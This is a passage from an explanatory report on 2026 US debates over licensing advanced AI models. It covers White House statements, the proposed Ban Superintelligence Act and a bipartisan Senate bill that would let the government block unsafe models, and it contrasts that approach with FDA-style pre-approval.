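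Critics of licensing also fear political control. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the Trump administration might require advanced models to be proven safe "just like an FDA drug", but the White House soon softened the message. In July 2026 its departing AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, ruled out formal licensing, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026). Even without licensing, officials have gained influence over releases. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at the Commerce Department's supposedly independent AI centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* describes how the voluntary testing framework stayed secret after officials completed it in August.

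These events support the fear of political control, but they happened without an approval law. A law could reduce the danger by requiring a published standard and letting companies appeal, or increase it by giving one official too much discretion. The proposed Ban Superintelligence Act leans towards giving one official discretion. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the act would require permits for work on "advanced" AI and let the head of a new department decide what counts as advanced. The worst offenders could go to prison for 20 years.

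Senators from both parties have been negotiating a more limited bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The government could block a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. In September the senators had not published a text and were still arguing about who should run the tests.

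As described, the Senate bill would apparently require the government to judge a model unsafe before stopping it, whereas a drug stays off the market until its maker has shown that it is safe. The difference matters most when the tests are inconclusive, as they often will be for a model with new abilities. Such a model could go on sale under the Senate bill but would have to wait under an FDA-style law.
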